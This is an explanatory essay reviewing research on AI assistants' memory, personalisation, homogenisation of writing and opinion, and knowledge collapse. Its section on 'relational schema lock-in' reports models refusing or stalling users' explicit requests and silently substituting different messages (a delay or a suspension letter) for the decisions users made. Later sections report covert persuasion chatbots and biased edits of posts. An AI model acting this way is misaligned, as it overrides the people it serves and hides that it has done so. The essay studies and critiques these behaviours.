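Preferences about how an assistant should behave are harder still, since people tend to reveal them through their reactions. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents four simulated users based on characters from television comedies. The users had preferences about things such as how much the agent should explain and whether it should ask before acting. Each user went through five events over four simulated months, and each event changed one preference. For example, a user might start insisting on approving messages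 after the agent had sent one too early.

An agent passed if it chose the right behaviour both before and after a user's preference changed. Agents without memory passed in 11.2% of cases, and those with the best memory system passed in 25.4%. When told the current preference, agents passed in 98.3% of cases, so they could follow a changed preference once they knew about it. The best memory system also carried preferences between work and private life. Where a user wanted different treatment in the two settings, agents with that system got both right 14.4% of the time, compared with 21.8% for agents without memory.

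An old preference can do harm even if the user still holds it, because the assistant may apply it more widely than the user meant. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, tested five models on 100 everyday decisions about matters such as health, money and safety. Adding the stored line "Prefers short, simple answers" raised the share of answers that left out critical information from 16% to 64% in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and from 4% to 12% in GPT-6 Luna, the least affected model. Between 78% and 96% of the answers with such gaps gave no sign that anything was missing.

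The stored line also led some models to choose for the user. On questions that depend on a person's priorities, such as which kind of life insurance to buy, Gemini picked an option without explaining the trade-off in 38% of answers. Without the stored line, almost no answers from any model did this. Short answers can still include essential information, as one 23-word answer about where to put a generator did when it gave the safety warning. Cahyono recovered much of the missing content by having models first list what the user had to know and then look at the user's profile.

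All these tests used invented users or questions, and they mostly measured facts, habits and style preferences. Values probably show up less clearly in a chat history. Someone who moves house will eventually mention the new address, but someone who has slowly become more forgiving may never say so.

### When history overrides a request

Sometimes an assistant resists a change that the user has stated outright. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) calls this *relational schema lock-in*. A relational schema is the understanding an assistant has built up of a particular user and how to help them. Lock-in occurs when this understanding overrides what the user is asking for now, without the user's authorisation.

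Yang first collected 118 public reports from people who had run into problems of this general kind. One user asked for a last image prompt, and the assistant refused. It listed the day's earlier "final" attempts and told the user they were procrastinating.

A controlled test followed. A simulated executive, who had removed a senior employee called Alex four months earlier, discussed the decision with an AI model for ten rounds. In one version the executive remained sure that it had been right. In another the executive had doubts but kept returning to the same view, and in a third came to regret it. The executive then asked for a message that went against the conversation. After the first two versions this was an offer to reinstate Alex, and after the third it was an announcement that ruled out Alex's return. Each of six models went through each version 15 times:

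| Model | Messages delivered, out of 45 | Delivered messages with unrequested changes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 26 | 9 |
| GLM-5 | 34 | 13 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 44 | 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 45 | 9 |

Five of the models delivered all 130 messages when given the same requests with no earlier conversation. The failures therefore depended on the history, although Kimi and GLM mostly objected to bringing Alex back, which suggests that they were also reacting to the decision itself. Claude rarely refused outright, and in 38 of its 41 failures to deliver, it asked the executive to explain or reconsider first. DeepSeek almost always wrote the message but often added unrequested apologies or self-criticism.

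A second scenario produced a more worrying result. A founder talked through plans to list a company on the stock market, decided to keep it private, and asked the model for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 replies contained that email. The model withheld the email in 45 replies, and in the other 36 it wrote one announcing a pause or delay instead of the founder's decision.

Yang then used scripted replies to test how such behaviour affected 360 adults in the United States. Each participant managed an imaginary $10,000 investment in a start-up and worked with an AI assistant on a letter encouraging others to invest. After the lead investor pulled out, all the participants chose to withdraw completely and asked the assistant for a letter cancelling the investment.

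When the assistant wrote the letter without comment, 88.3% of participants sent it. When it reopened the decision first, between 46.8% and 59.6% did, depending on how it raised the question. Mentioning the participant's earlier reasons made no detectable difference compared with a general challenge, so the interruption may have mattered more than the assistant's use of memory. Even asking permission to give a view reduced sending to 60.7%.

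In the last group, the assistant wrote a letter that suspended the investment instead of cancelling it, and did not point this out. Three-quarters of the group sent that letter, and only 11.7% sent a cancellation. People in this group were no more likely than those with an obedient assistant to feel that it had questioned their decision or tried to change their mind. Of the 45 who sent the suspension letter, 11 said afterwards that they wanted to cancel. The other 34 said they wanted to suspend, but by then they had already sent the letter, so it is unclear whether they had changed their minds beforehand or were going along with what they had done.

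The original instruction may not have been a firm wish either. Even among participants whose assistant obeyed at once, 43.3% said at the end that they would rather suspend than cancel. The investment was imaginary, participants had only a few buttons to choose from, and the whole history fitted into one session, so the experiment provides little evidence about memory built up over months. In the test of the six models, the user also gave no reason for changing direction, and a person might well ask what had happened if a colleague reversed a long-held position that way.

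Yang contrasts relational schema lock-in, which gives too much weight to who the user used to be, with sycophancy, which gives too much weight to what the user expresses now. Reducing one could make the other worse, and neither the latest request nor the long record is a reliable guide to what someone would stand by on reflection. Substituting a different letter is worse than asking "are you sure?", because it takes the decision away without the user noticing. The question may be tiresome, but the user knows about the disagreement and can overrule the assistant. An assistant could avoid both faults by writing the letter as requested and adding its doubts underneath.

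It also matters whether the user has given the assistant permission to hold them to an earlier decision. In one of the public reports, a programmer who wanted to learn told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for a complete piece of code, the assistant declined, and the programmer was delighted. The assistant was enforcing the programmer's own rule, as it would be if the woman with the noisy neighbour had told it to hold her angry letters until morning.

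### Which self should have a say

Whether an assistant is wrong to hold someone to their old values depends on how much those values should still count. Philosophers have discussed this mainly in connection with large decisions. L. A. Paul calls an experience *personally transformative* if it changes what a person values, as becoming a parent often does. Someone who doesn't want children may know that they would be devoted to a child if they had one. Their present values can't simply settle the choice, because having a child may change those values.

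In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) proposes that a person should choose as if on behalf of a group of their past, present and future selves. Each self's values get some weight, and the best option is the one with the highest weighted average. In one of the book's examples, Blandine wanted for years to be a musician but has lost all interest and now wants to study physics. On the same day, she receives offers from a band and a university.

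Suppose, with invented numbers, that her past self rates the band 10 and physics 2, while her present self rates the band 1 and physics 8. If her past self gets a fifth of the weight, physics scores 6.8 and the band scores 2.8. The band wins only if her past self gets more than about 47% of the weight. An assistant with years of messages about music and a few weeks of messages about physics could easily give her past self that much.

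*Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), Pettigrew's short essay for the philosophy blog Open for Debate, argues that future selves have a claim on today's decisions because those decisions affect them. Past selves may also have a claim if they made sacrifices that put the person where they are now. If Blandine can afford university only because she spent her twenties saving for a recording studio, her earlier self may deserve some say. But an assistant's memory doesn't weight past selves by what they sacrificed. In the DeepMind model, with λ at 0.1, the last ten steps account for 65% of the assistant's picture of the user, whether or not the user gave anything up during them.

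Tomašev and colleagues use Pettigrew's idea to interpret their result, arguing that an assistant that learns only from the past gives no weight to the person its user will become. That is a fair criticism, but the idea also counts against their measure of utility, which rises when people fit their circumstances better. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Aneri, has to choose between joining the police and working in conservation. She values conformity slightly more than directing her own work, and she knows that police work would make her value conformity more. She would then fit that job very slightly better than she would fit the conservation job now. The model counts this as a gain, but Aneri could reasonably object to becoming more conformist, and an assistant that reminded her of this would help her.

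An assistant can't always settle the matter by predicting how a person will later feel about her choice, either. Cheragh, also from the book, is thinking of writing a novel. If she writes it, her standards will rise and she will wish she hadn't bothered. If she doesn't, her standards will stay as they are and she will wish she had.

The case against holding people to their past values is clearest when they already want to change. Giang values seriousness in everything but wishes he valued it a little less, and he expects that spending time with a more light-hearted friend would help. An assistant that learned his tastes from his history would keep suggesting solemn films and earnest conversation. Its suggestions would match his preferences but work against his wish to have different ones, and in Frankfurt's terms that wish shows which preferences he identifies with. If he told the assistant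 about the wish, it could use the same memory to help him by suggesting a comedy now and then.

A user's permission does not settle every case in which an assistant holds them to their past values. Fernando's pension scheme offers to give a tenth of his pension to charity after he retires, a decision he can't reverse once he has made it. He approves of the idea now, but expects that once retired he will want his children to have the money. Similarly, if he gave an assistant a standing instruction that he could never cancel, he would have authorised it, but it would bind him in retirement, after he had come to disagree with it.

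## How shared models can make views and expression more alike

In the lock-in model, groups could grow alike through social influence, or because every assistant carried some of its developer's values. Something like the second could happen in practice, since over a billion people use a small number of language models. If every household on the street with the noisy saw asked the same language model to draft its complaints, the letters would probably share a tone, and perhaps a view of what neighbours owe each other, because the model would make them all more like its own writing.

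Adapting to each user can counteract this convergence. If each assistant picks up its user's way of writing, the letters stay distinct. If each assistant also takes its user's side, the households' opinions may end up further apart than they started. Neighbours could therefore come to write more alike while agreeing less, so evidence about wording does not show how people's views are changing.

### When personalisation preserves variety

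Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, modelled what happens to style. They describe a style as a set of probabilities, such as how often someone uses each word or type of sentence. Each writer has a preferred style r and a current style p, and the assistant has a style q. After each use, the writer's style becomes:

p(next) = (1 − α)p + α[(1 − λ)r + λq]

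Here α sets how quickly the writer adapts, and λ sets how far they conform to the assistant instead of following their own preference. If everyone uses the same unchanging assistant, each writer ends up at (1 − λ)r + λq. The difference between any two writers then shrinks to 1 − λ of the difference between their preferred styles, or one fifth when λ = 0.8.

A developer might retrain the shared model on what its users write. The users then converge around a weighted average of their own preferences instead of the developer's original style. But if they all conform equally, the differences between them end up as small as they would without retraining.

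In the personalised version, each assistant learns partly from its own user, with weight ρ, and partly from everybody, with weight 1 − ρ. The share of the original difference that survives is (1 − λ)/(1 − ρλ):

| Weight on the user's own writing (ρ) | Difference left at λ = 0.5 | Difference left at λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 91% | 71% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

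Personalisation preserves variety in this model if people keep some preference of their own (λ below 1) and the assistant learns mostly from the individual. Partial personalisation preserves much less. When conformity is strong, an assistant that gives its user's writing half the weight still removes two-thirds of the difference.

Most real assistants add a profile of the user to a model that all users share. The table still holds if the assistant always mixes the user's style with a fixed one in the proportions ρ and 1 − ρ. But a profile that records someone's job and dislike of long answers probably captures little of how they write, which would put ρ near the top of the table. Thejaswi and colleagues tested their model only on invented populations, so nobody knows the values of λ and ρ for a real product.

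### Who supplies the idea

Doshi and Hauser (2024) ran the best-known early experiment, reported in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*. They asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. Some worked alone, while others could ask GPT-4 for one short story idea or up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing who had been offered help.

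Stories by writers who could get five AI ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness than unaided stories. Usefulness here meant suitability for the audience and promise as a book. Writers who scored lowest on a separate creativity test gained the most, and the highest scorers gained almost nothing. But the stories by writers with access to AI ideas were also more similar to one another. The increase was about a tenth of the range of similarity scores among the unaided stories, and offering five ideas instead of one hardly reduced it. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, because each writer does better with AI while readers as a group get a narrower choice of stories.

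These writers could receive ideas but could not discuss them with the model or ask it to edit. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, separated the two kinds of help. They had native and non-native speakers of English write metaphors, either alone, with ideas from an AI, or with an AI that only helped them explain a metaphor they had already thought of. The table gives the average similarity of each metaphor to the rest, so higher numbers mean less variety:

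| | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI supplied ideas | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| AI helped with the explanation | 0.426 | 0.409 |

Without AI, the non-native speakers produced more varied metaphors than the native speakers. When the AI supplied the ideas, this difference was no longer detectable, although the experiment could not establish that it had shrunk. When the AI helped with the explanations, the metaphors stayed about as varied as before, but the explanations became more similar in style. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) reports that Sourati and colleagues found a similar pattern in 880,000 texts, with the style becoming more uniform while the core content was preserved.

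Language models can change the meaning of a text when they edit it. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, took 86 essays on self-driving cars that students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and had three models revise them. The students' own revisions had changed the meaning slightly and in various directions, but the models changed it more and in much the same direction each time, even when told to correct only the grammar. One student had written that the benefits of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, and a model asked to correct the grammar changed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

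Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness. Those who let a model write much of the essay were 69% more likely to take a neutral position than those without access to one. Essays by people who used the model only for information or advice were about as varied as the unaided ones. However, fewer than thirty people were heavy users, and participants chose how much to use the model. People with no firm opinion may have been more willing to let it write for them.

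People can also restore some of the lost variety. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) reports two experiments, with 600 participants in total, in which some people could use an AI freely while writing a story or a product pitch. The AI's full drafts were very similar, and its stories often began with "I woke up". Most participants asked for a draft but revised it, which restored much of the variety. Participants who could earn a bonus for originality wrote more varied pitches than those rewarded for quality. Their stories also tended to be more varied, but the difference was not statistically significant. Both groups produced less varied work than people writing alone. Participants with more experience of AI relied more on its suggestions.

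An assistant can even increase variety if it gets people to develop their own thoughts. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), people came up with product ideas and then refined them with an AI that asked questions, and the refined ideas were more varied than the originals. This suggests that an assistant's design matters at least as much as the fact that people share it.

### Small edits to messages between people

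An assistant that edits a message also affects the people who read it. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models from five families to draft or improve social media posts on 13 disputed topics while preserving the original meaning. Software then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

The models' edits shifted the opinions in people's posts in broadly similar directions, for example towards gun control and against atheism. This was true even of edits that kept a post on its original side of the issue, which users would be most likely to accept. A model's answers about an issue were a poor guide to how it would edit posts on that issue. When asked directly about atheism, the models gave favourable answers, but their edits tended to make other people's posts less favourable to it.

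To see what many such edits could do, Tsirtsis and colleagues extended the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a standard model of how opinions spread. Each person repeatedly averages their original opinion with the opinions they see from their contacts:

x(next) = s × original opinion + (1 − s) × average opinion seen

The weight s is the person's stubbornness. The AI changes what people see by turning an opinion x into mx + (1 − m)ν, where ν is the one opinion it leaves unchanged and a smaller m means heavier editing. If everyone is equally stubborn and contacts influence each other equally, the final shift in average opinion is the shift from a single round of editing multiplied by:

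(1 − s)/(s + (1 − s)(1 − m))

Suppose, as an invented example, that the average opinion is 0.40, ν is 0.80 and m is 0.9. One round of editing moves the average post by 0.04, and the population then settles as follows:

| Stubbornness (s) | Multiplier | Final average opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.44 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 0.48 |
| 0.1 | 4.7 | 0.59 |

The effect builds up because people whose views have moved a little write their next post from the new position, and the AI nudges that post too. In the last row, a population that leaned against a proposal ends up leaning towards it. In the first row, people are stubborn enough that the final shift is smaller than the shift from a single edit.

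This kind of shift can happen without any loss of variety. In this model, if everyone listened equally to everyone else, the whole population would move together, and the difference between any two people would end up the same with or without the AI. A survey that measured only how much people disagreed would miss the change.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran the model on real connections between about 80,000 Twitter users. They assumed that 60% of users had every post edited, and gave the edits the biases they had measured in Google's Gemma 3. Across the populations they tried, average opinion on abortion moved up to 8.9 times as far as a single round of editing would have moved it. However, the researchers invented the users' opinions and stubbornness, and the simulated users never rejected an edit. LinkedIn has since withdrawn its tool for improving posts, which was one of the main examples.

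A platform can also influence the direction of the bias. X has a button that asks its chatbot, Grok, to explain a post. Tsirtsis and colleagues reproduced this feature with 78 old posts about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life. Grok's comments supported the pro-choice posts 35% of the time and the pro-life posts more than half the time. The researchers traced the difference to a single instruction from X, which told Grok to offer "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives". When they left out that instruction, they found no significant bias.

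### Simulated discussions and simulated people

These edits were the same for every user. In *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, Grisold and Schneider (2026) examined what might happen when an assistant has information about the person it is talking to. They simulated 50,000 group discussions of controversial statements, with language models playing both the people and the assistant. Over seven rounds, each simulated person exchanged views with another group member and, in most versions, with an assistant. The assistant was told to agree, disagree or stay neutral. In some cases it had no information about the person, and in others it had their answer to the question or a profile that included details such as their religion.

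The researchers measured how far a group's final average rating, on a five-point scale, differed from that of a group without an assistant. In mixed groups, a neutral assistant with no information made the smallest difference (0.069 points). An assistant that disagreed made a difference of 0.123 points with no information and 0.211 points with a profile, the largest of all. Personalising assistants with profiles made those that agreed or disagreed more influential, but had no clear effect on neutral ones.

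Neutral assistants had a larger effect in like-minded groups (0.123 points). Simulated people who met only others like themselves tended to drift towards stronger views, and neutral assistants moved them back towards the middle.

The measure ignores the direction of opinion change, so it cannot show whether personalised assistants polarise people. The most influential assistant argued with its user, which could just as well make opinions more moderate. Flattering assistants had less influence, partly because people who already agreed strongly could not shift further in that direction. All the differences were small, and Grisold and Schneider present their results as hypotheses to test.

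Using language models to simulate people creates a further problem, because the simulated people are often too alike to begin with. Dong and Yakura created a simulated counterpart for each of their writers, matched on traits such as age, education and first language. Even the best set of simulated metaphors was only about three-quarters as diverse as those written by unaided humans. Making the models' output more random helped up to a point. One model got past that point, but about one in seven of its words was then gibberish.

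Shared models can make views more alike partly because the training that makes them helpful also narrows the range of opinions they express. Models also tend to give members of a social group the same typical views, although real members disagree among themselves. Describing people in more detail doesn't reliably solve this. Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, tested seven models on 100 open-ended questions and found that a single sentence giving an occupation produced most of the available gain in diversity. Adding age, race, gender and location sometimes reduced diversity. Using several models may not help much either, since *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) reports that models agreed with one another several times more than they agreed with human readers.

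The choice of model can affect how far opinions converge in a simulated discussion. Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026), in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, had groups of ten simulated people discuss subsidies for electric cars. Over 20 rounds, the spread of opinion (the standard deviation on a scale from −1 to 1) fell from 0.47 to 0.08 when Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the people, but only to 0.36 with Claude Sonnet 5.

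They then asked the simulated people for their opinions repeatedly without letting them hear one another. The spread rose to 0.60 with GPT-4.1 and fell to 0.14 with Claude Opus 5. Some of what looks like social influence in these simulations may therefore be a tendency of the model. Grisold and Schneider partly guarded against this by using three models. The results were broadly similar across models for which kinds of assistant had the most influence, but much less similar for which statements were affected.

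### What happens to real people's opinions

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) is the closest test of an assistant's influence in ordinary use. The researchers built a general-purpose chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some of the voters had a version that quietly argued against their existing view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.

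The covert version of the chatbot moved people's views on basic income by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero. A single conversation in which the chatbot openly argued its case moved another group by 0.36. The covert version had little effect largely because basic income rarely came up. Even after the researchers added news stories and suggested questions about the economy, 40% of the people assigned to the covert version never saw it mentioned.

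This is good evidence that an assistant can't easily change its users' politics in the background. It is less relevant to edited posts, because someone who asks for help with a post about abortion has already raised the subject, and the edit reaches readers who never used the assistant. The experiment also covered only one policy. It doesn't show whether an assistant that agrees with its users would entrench their views, because the chatbot argued against what people already thought.

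Evidence on the effects of personalisation is mixed. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot every day for five days. Changes in how close people felt to the chatbot, and how competent they thought it was, came mainly from repeated use rather than personalisation. The paper cites a large study by Hackenburg and colleagues in which tailoring political arguments to the individual added little compared with other factors, such as model size. But it also cites work by Matz and colleagues in which messages matched to people's personalities were clearly more persuasive. The Hackenburg study gives some reason to doubt that, at least in politics, profiles matter as much for real people as they did for simulated ones.

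Some conversations with AI reduce hostility. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), American Democrats and Republicans discussed an issue they cared about with a chatbot that had its own party and position. Polarisation fell when the chatbot defied people's expectations of its party. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) compared a chatbot that kept trying to win the argument with one that looked for common ground, and found that the two styles changed people's attitudes towards the other side differently. But researchers designed these chatbots for these studies, and an everyday assistant that takes its user's side might have a different effect.

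### When likeness is a loss

People have good reasons to write alike. Shared conventions make a text easier to understand, and nobody needs an original style for a notice about when the water will be off. Thejaswi and colleagues represent the trade-off as a game in which each writer chooses λ, how far to conform. A writer benefits from being easy to read (b), pays a cost for departing from their own style (c) and benefits from being different from others (θ). When all writers have the same values and b is more than twice θ, they each choose the first level of conformity below, while the second would be best for the group:

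- chosen by each writer: λ = (b − θ)/(b − θ + c)
- best for everyone together: λ = (b − 2θ)/(b − 2θ + c)

With b = 3, c = 1 and θ = 1, writers choose a conformity level of 0.67, although 0.5 would be better for them all. Variety, measured by squared differences in style, would be 2.25 times as great at 0.5. The gap is due to an externality, since each writer who conforms also makes everyone else less distinctive. If nobody values being different (θ = 0), the two levels are the same and similarity does no harm.

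A research field benefits from people trying different things. Abdulhai and colleagues cite a study by Hao and colleagues in which scientists who used AI had three to five times the output and citations, while science as a whole covered a narrower range of topics. AI use can also shift the standards by which research is judged. At a leading machine-learning conference in 2026, detection software classified 21% of the reviews of submitted papers as AI-generated. When Abdulhai and colleagues compared AI and human reviews of the same papers, scores in the AI reviews were a full point higher on average. The AI reviews also emphasised clarity and significance less, and reproducibility more. No one at the conference decided to give reproducibility more weight, though it is a reasonable thing to care about.

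The loss also falls unevenly. In the monoculture model, a writer who uses a fixed shared assistant moves by λ times the distance between their preferred style and the assistant's, so someone who starts four times as far away moves four times as far. People whose style is already close to the assistant's may hardly notice, while a small community with a distant style loses much of what made its writing distinctive. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) describes research that found this kind of shift, with AI suggestions moving culturally distinct writing towards the styles that models handle best. Because the community is small, a measure of average variety across the whole population might barely change.

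AI can also help non-native English speakers. Dong and Yakura let them work with the AI in their own language and then translated the results. Over a third chose this option, and their metaphors were slightly more varied than those of non-native speakers who worked in English, although the researchers treat this comparison as exploratory.

On the street with the saw, uniformly polite letters might prevent several feuds, and the residents could be glad to lose some colourful language. But if the assistant also turns every serious grievance into a mild request, the man with the saw may not realise how angry his neighbours are, and people who share his view of Sunday mornings may not find out that others do too.

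## How good personal advice can erode common knowledge

Before she had an assistant, the woman with the noisy neighbour might have rung the council, learned how the noise rules work and told other people on the street. An assistant can tell her within seconds what to do about her neighbour's saw. That saves her trouble, but the other residents learn nothing, and she may not learn much herself.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical model of what could happen if a whole society relied on personalised AI advice. In the model, good personal advice helps everyone who receives it, yet it can eventually leave people worse off than if they had never had it. The model is purely theoretical and was not fitted to data.

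### A benefit that learners don't count

The model divides knowledge into two kinds. *General knowledge*, such as how a disease works, is useful to many people. *Context-specific knowledge*, such as a patient's symptoms, concerns one case. Working through a problem usually produces some of both. The person doing the work benefits mainly from the context-specific part. The general part is an externality because it spreads to everyone else.

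Suppose 1,000 programmers each have a bug to fix. Working out a fix takes 10 units of effort and produces 12 units of benefit for the programmer, plus a lesson worth 0.01 units to each of the others. When everyone does this, each programmer gains 2 units from their own work and about 10 from other people's lessons, or about 12 in total. Then an assistant offers each of them a slightly worse fix, worth 9 units, for no effort. Anyone who accepts gets 9 units instead of 2 and still benefits from other people's lessons, so they all accept. The lessons then stop, and everyone ends up with 9 units instead of about 12.

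A better assistant could make up for this loss. If its fixes were worth 15, the programmers would be better off even without the lessons. Acemoglu and colleagues rule this out for very accurate advice by assuming that context-specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge. For example, a perfect list of a patient's symptoms is no use to a doctor who knows nothing about the disease.

### How the stock of knowledge changes

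In each period, a new group of people inherits the general knowledge that earlier groups built up. Each person has to estimate something general and something about their own situation. The model measures knowledge as precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of the error. With most of the constants set to 1, the main equations are:

- knowledge of one's own situation: Y = 1 + e + a
- payoff: G(X) × G(Y) − e^α/α
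- next period's general knowledge: 1/X(next) = 1/(X + Ie) + d

Here e is a person's effort, a is the accuracy of the AI's advice, X is the stock of general knowledge and I is the number of people who pool what they learn. The constant d sets how fast general knowledge goes out of date, and α sets how steeply the burden of effort rises. G is the chance that an estimate is close enough to be useful, which is 2Φ(√X) − 1 for an estimate with precision X, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

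Each person chooses the effort that maximises their own payoff. They ignore its effect on X(next), because one person's contribution is tiny and benefits only later groups. More accurate advice reduces effort, because people who already have good advice gain less from learning more. A larger stock of general knowledge increases effort, because it helps people make better use of what they learn about their own case. A fall in the stock therefore reduces the effort that would rebuild it.

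The table shows results for invented settings (α = 2, I = 10 and d = 0.1):

| Accuracy of advice (a) | Payoff when advice first arrives | Long-run chance of getting the general part right | Long-run chance of getting one's own situation right | Long-run payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.66 | 94% | 72% | 0.66 |
| 1.5 | 0.83 | 86% | 89% | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 58% | 99% | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 26% | over 99% | 0.26 |

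The first people to get the advice always gain, because they still have the general knowledge that others worked for. The long-run payoff rises and then falls as the advice becomes more accurate. Once people almost always get their own situation right, further accuracy adds little, while each loss of general knowledge does more damage as less of it remains. Everyone in the model makes the best choice for themselves, so the decline doesn't come from laziness or mistakes.

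Better pooling of what people learn has the opposite effect. Raising the parameter I from 10 to 100 increases the long-run payoff at an accuracy of 5 from 0.58 to 0.86. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that wider pooling always raises the payoff in a society that still has general knowledge, because each person's effort helps more people and the larger stock of general knowledge makes effort more worthwhile.

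AI might also improve the pooling of knowledge, but in the model this keeps the stock of common knowledge from shrinking only if pooling grows exponentially with the accuracy of its advice. With the settings above, if accuracy rose from 5 to 10, the pool would need about sixteen times as many people. AI can also pool knowledge badly. In a companion paper, *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues find that replacing specialised local systems with a single global one makes learning worse on at least one subject.

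### When the stock disappears altogether

In the table, general knowledge shrinks gradually as advice improves. Whether it can collapse suddenly depends on the *elasticity of effort*, ε = 1/(α − 1). If the reward for learning falls by 1%, people cut their effort by about ε%.

The critical value of ε is 4. When the stock X is very small, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to X². The reward for learning is proportional to √X, so the effort people choose is proportional to X^(ε/2). If ε is below 4, people do more than enough to maintain a small stock, and it grows back to a single stable level. If ε is above 4, they do too little, and a small stock shrinks to zero.

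With ε above 4, a society can have two stable outcomes, one with plenty of general knowledge and one with none. It reaches the first if it starts above a tipping point and the second if it starts below. More accurate advice lowers the level of general knowledge in the first outcome and raises the tipping point until the two meet. Beyond that accuracy, every society ends up with no general knowledge, however much it had at the start, which Acemoglu and colleagues call complete collapse.

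An elasticity of 4 is very high, because it means that people would cut their effort to a sixteenth if the reward for learning halved. That might be realistic for reading a manual, but it is hard to believe for a surgeon's learning. The paper doesn't estimate the elasticity, and it acknowledges that compulsory training can keep effort from falling so sharply. Still, advice can do a lot of harm without a sudden collapse. In the table, which uses an elasticity of only 1, the long-run payoff at an accuracy of 10 is 60% lower than without AI.

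### Making advice less accurate on purpose

If AI advice is more accurate than is best in the long run, the model implies that a regulator should add random errors to it. For societies with two stable outcomes, Acemoglu and colleagues derive a two-phase policy. The regulator first suppresses the advice completely, until people have rebuilt enough general knowledge to pass the tipping point. It then allows the advice permanently, but only up to the accuracy that is best in the long run. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes this as a temporary moratorium followed by a permanent cap.

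A cap on accuracy or a moratorium would hurt people who need advice now. In the example, the first people to receive advice with an accuracy of 5 get a payoff of 0.93. A cap of 1.5 would reduce that to 0.83, and a moratorium to 0.66. In practice, someone who can't afford a lawyer might lose their home, or a patient might go without a diagnosis, so that later generations would know more. The paper's policy analysis gives these losses no weight because it averages welfare over an endless future, and a temporary loss doesn't change that average. A regulator who cared about people alive today would have reason to choose a looser cap or a shorter moratorium.

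The cap would also be hard to set. As pooling becomes very large, the best accuracy approaches 1/α of the accuracy that causes complete collapse. When ε is above 4, α is below 1.25, so the best accuracy is more than 80% of that level, and a regulator who set the cap 25% too high would allow complete collapse.

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, add that no company wants to make its own product worse, and that governments would struggle to define accuracy or check it across borders. They think regulators could manage it in some professions that already restrict how people give advice, but they prefer better pooling, which the model also supports and which doesn't require anyone to receive bad advice.

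### Stack Overflow, Wikipedia and Reddit

Acemoglu and colleagues point to Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions in public, as evidence that AI is already reducing shared knowledge. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites. Two were for Russian and Chinese programmers, who had limited access to ChatGPT, and two were for mathematics, which ChatGPT was bad at then.

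Six months after ChatGPT's release, posts on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25% relative to those sites. The average fall over the six months was 15%. Beginners and experts cut back by similar amounts, and the votes that posts received hardly changed, so the missing posts were not just poor or repetitive ones.

The decline has since gone much further. According to KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026), new questions per month fell from 109,120 in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to 17,915 in December 2024 and 969 in September 2026. They had already been falling since a peak of 207,169 in March 2014, and many users blame the site's unfriendliness to beginners. But if questions had kept falling at the average rate between that peak and ChatGPT's release, there would still have been about 80,000 in September 2026.

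Easy questions have disappeared fastest. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, used AI to classify a sample of 54,600 questions about the programming language Python. Over the three years after ChatGPT's release, the share of basic questions fell from about a third to 6.7%, while the share of advanced ones rose from 15% to 53.8%. But if the same shares applied to the whole site, the number of advanced questions would have fallen from about 16,000 a month to about 2,200.

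The evidence from Wikipedia is weaker. In *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 write versions of 2,206 popular, recently created articles, then compared the articles it could imitate well with those it couldn't. After ChatGPT's release, views of the first group during an article's first six months fell by about 29,000 a month relative to the second, mainly because the second group gained readers. Edits also fell by about seven a month relative to the second group, but that result was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

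Acemoglu and colleagues cite this study as a sign that people read and write less on Wikipedia, though only the fall in reading has strong support. The data also end in November 2023. *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (2024) found no significant change in the number of editors in most languages.

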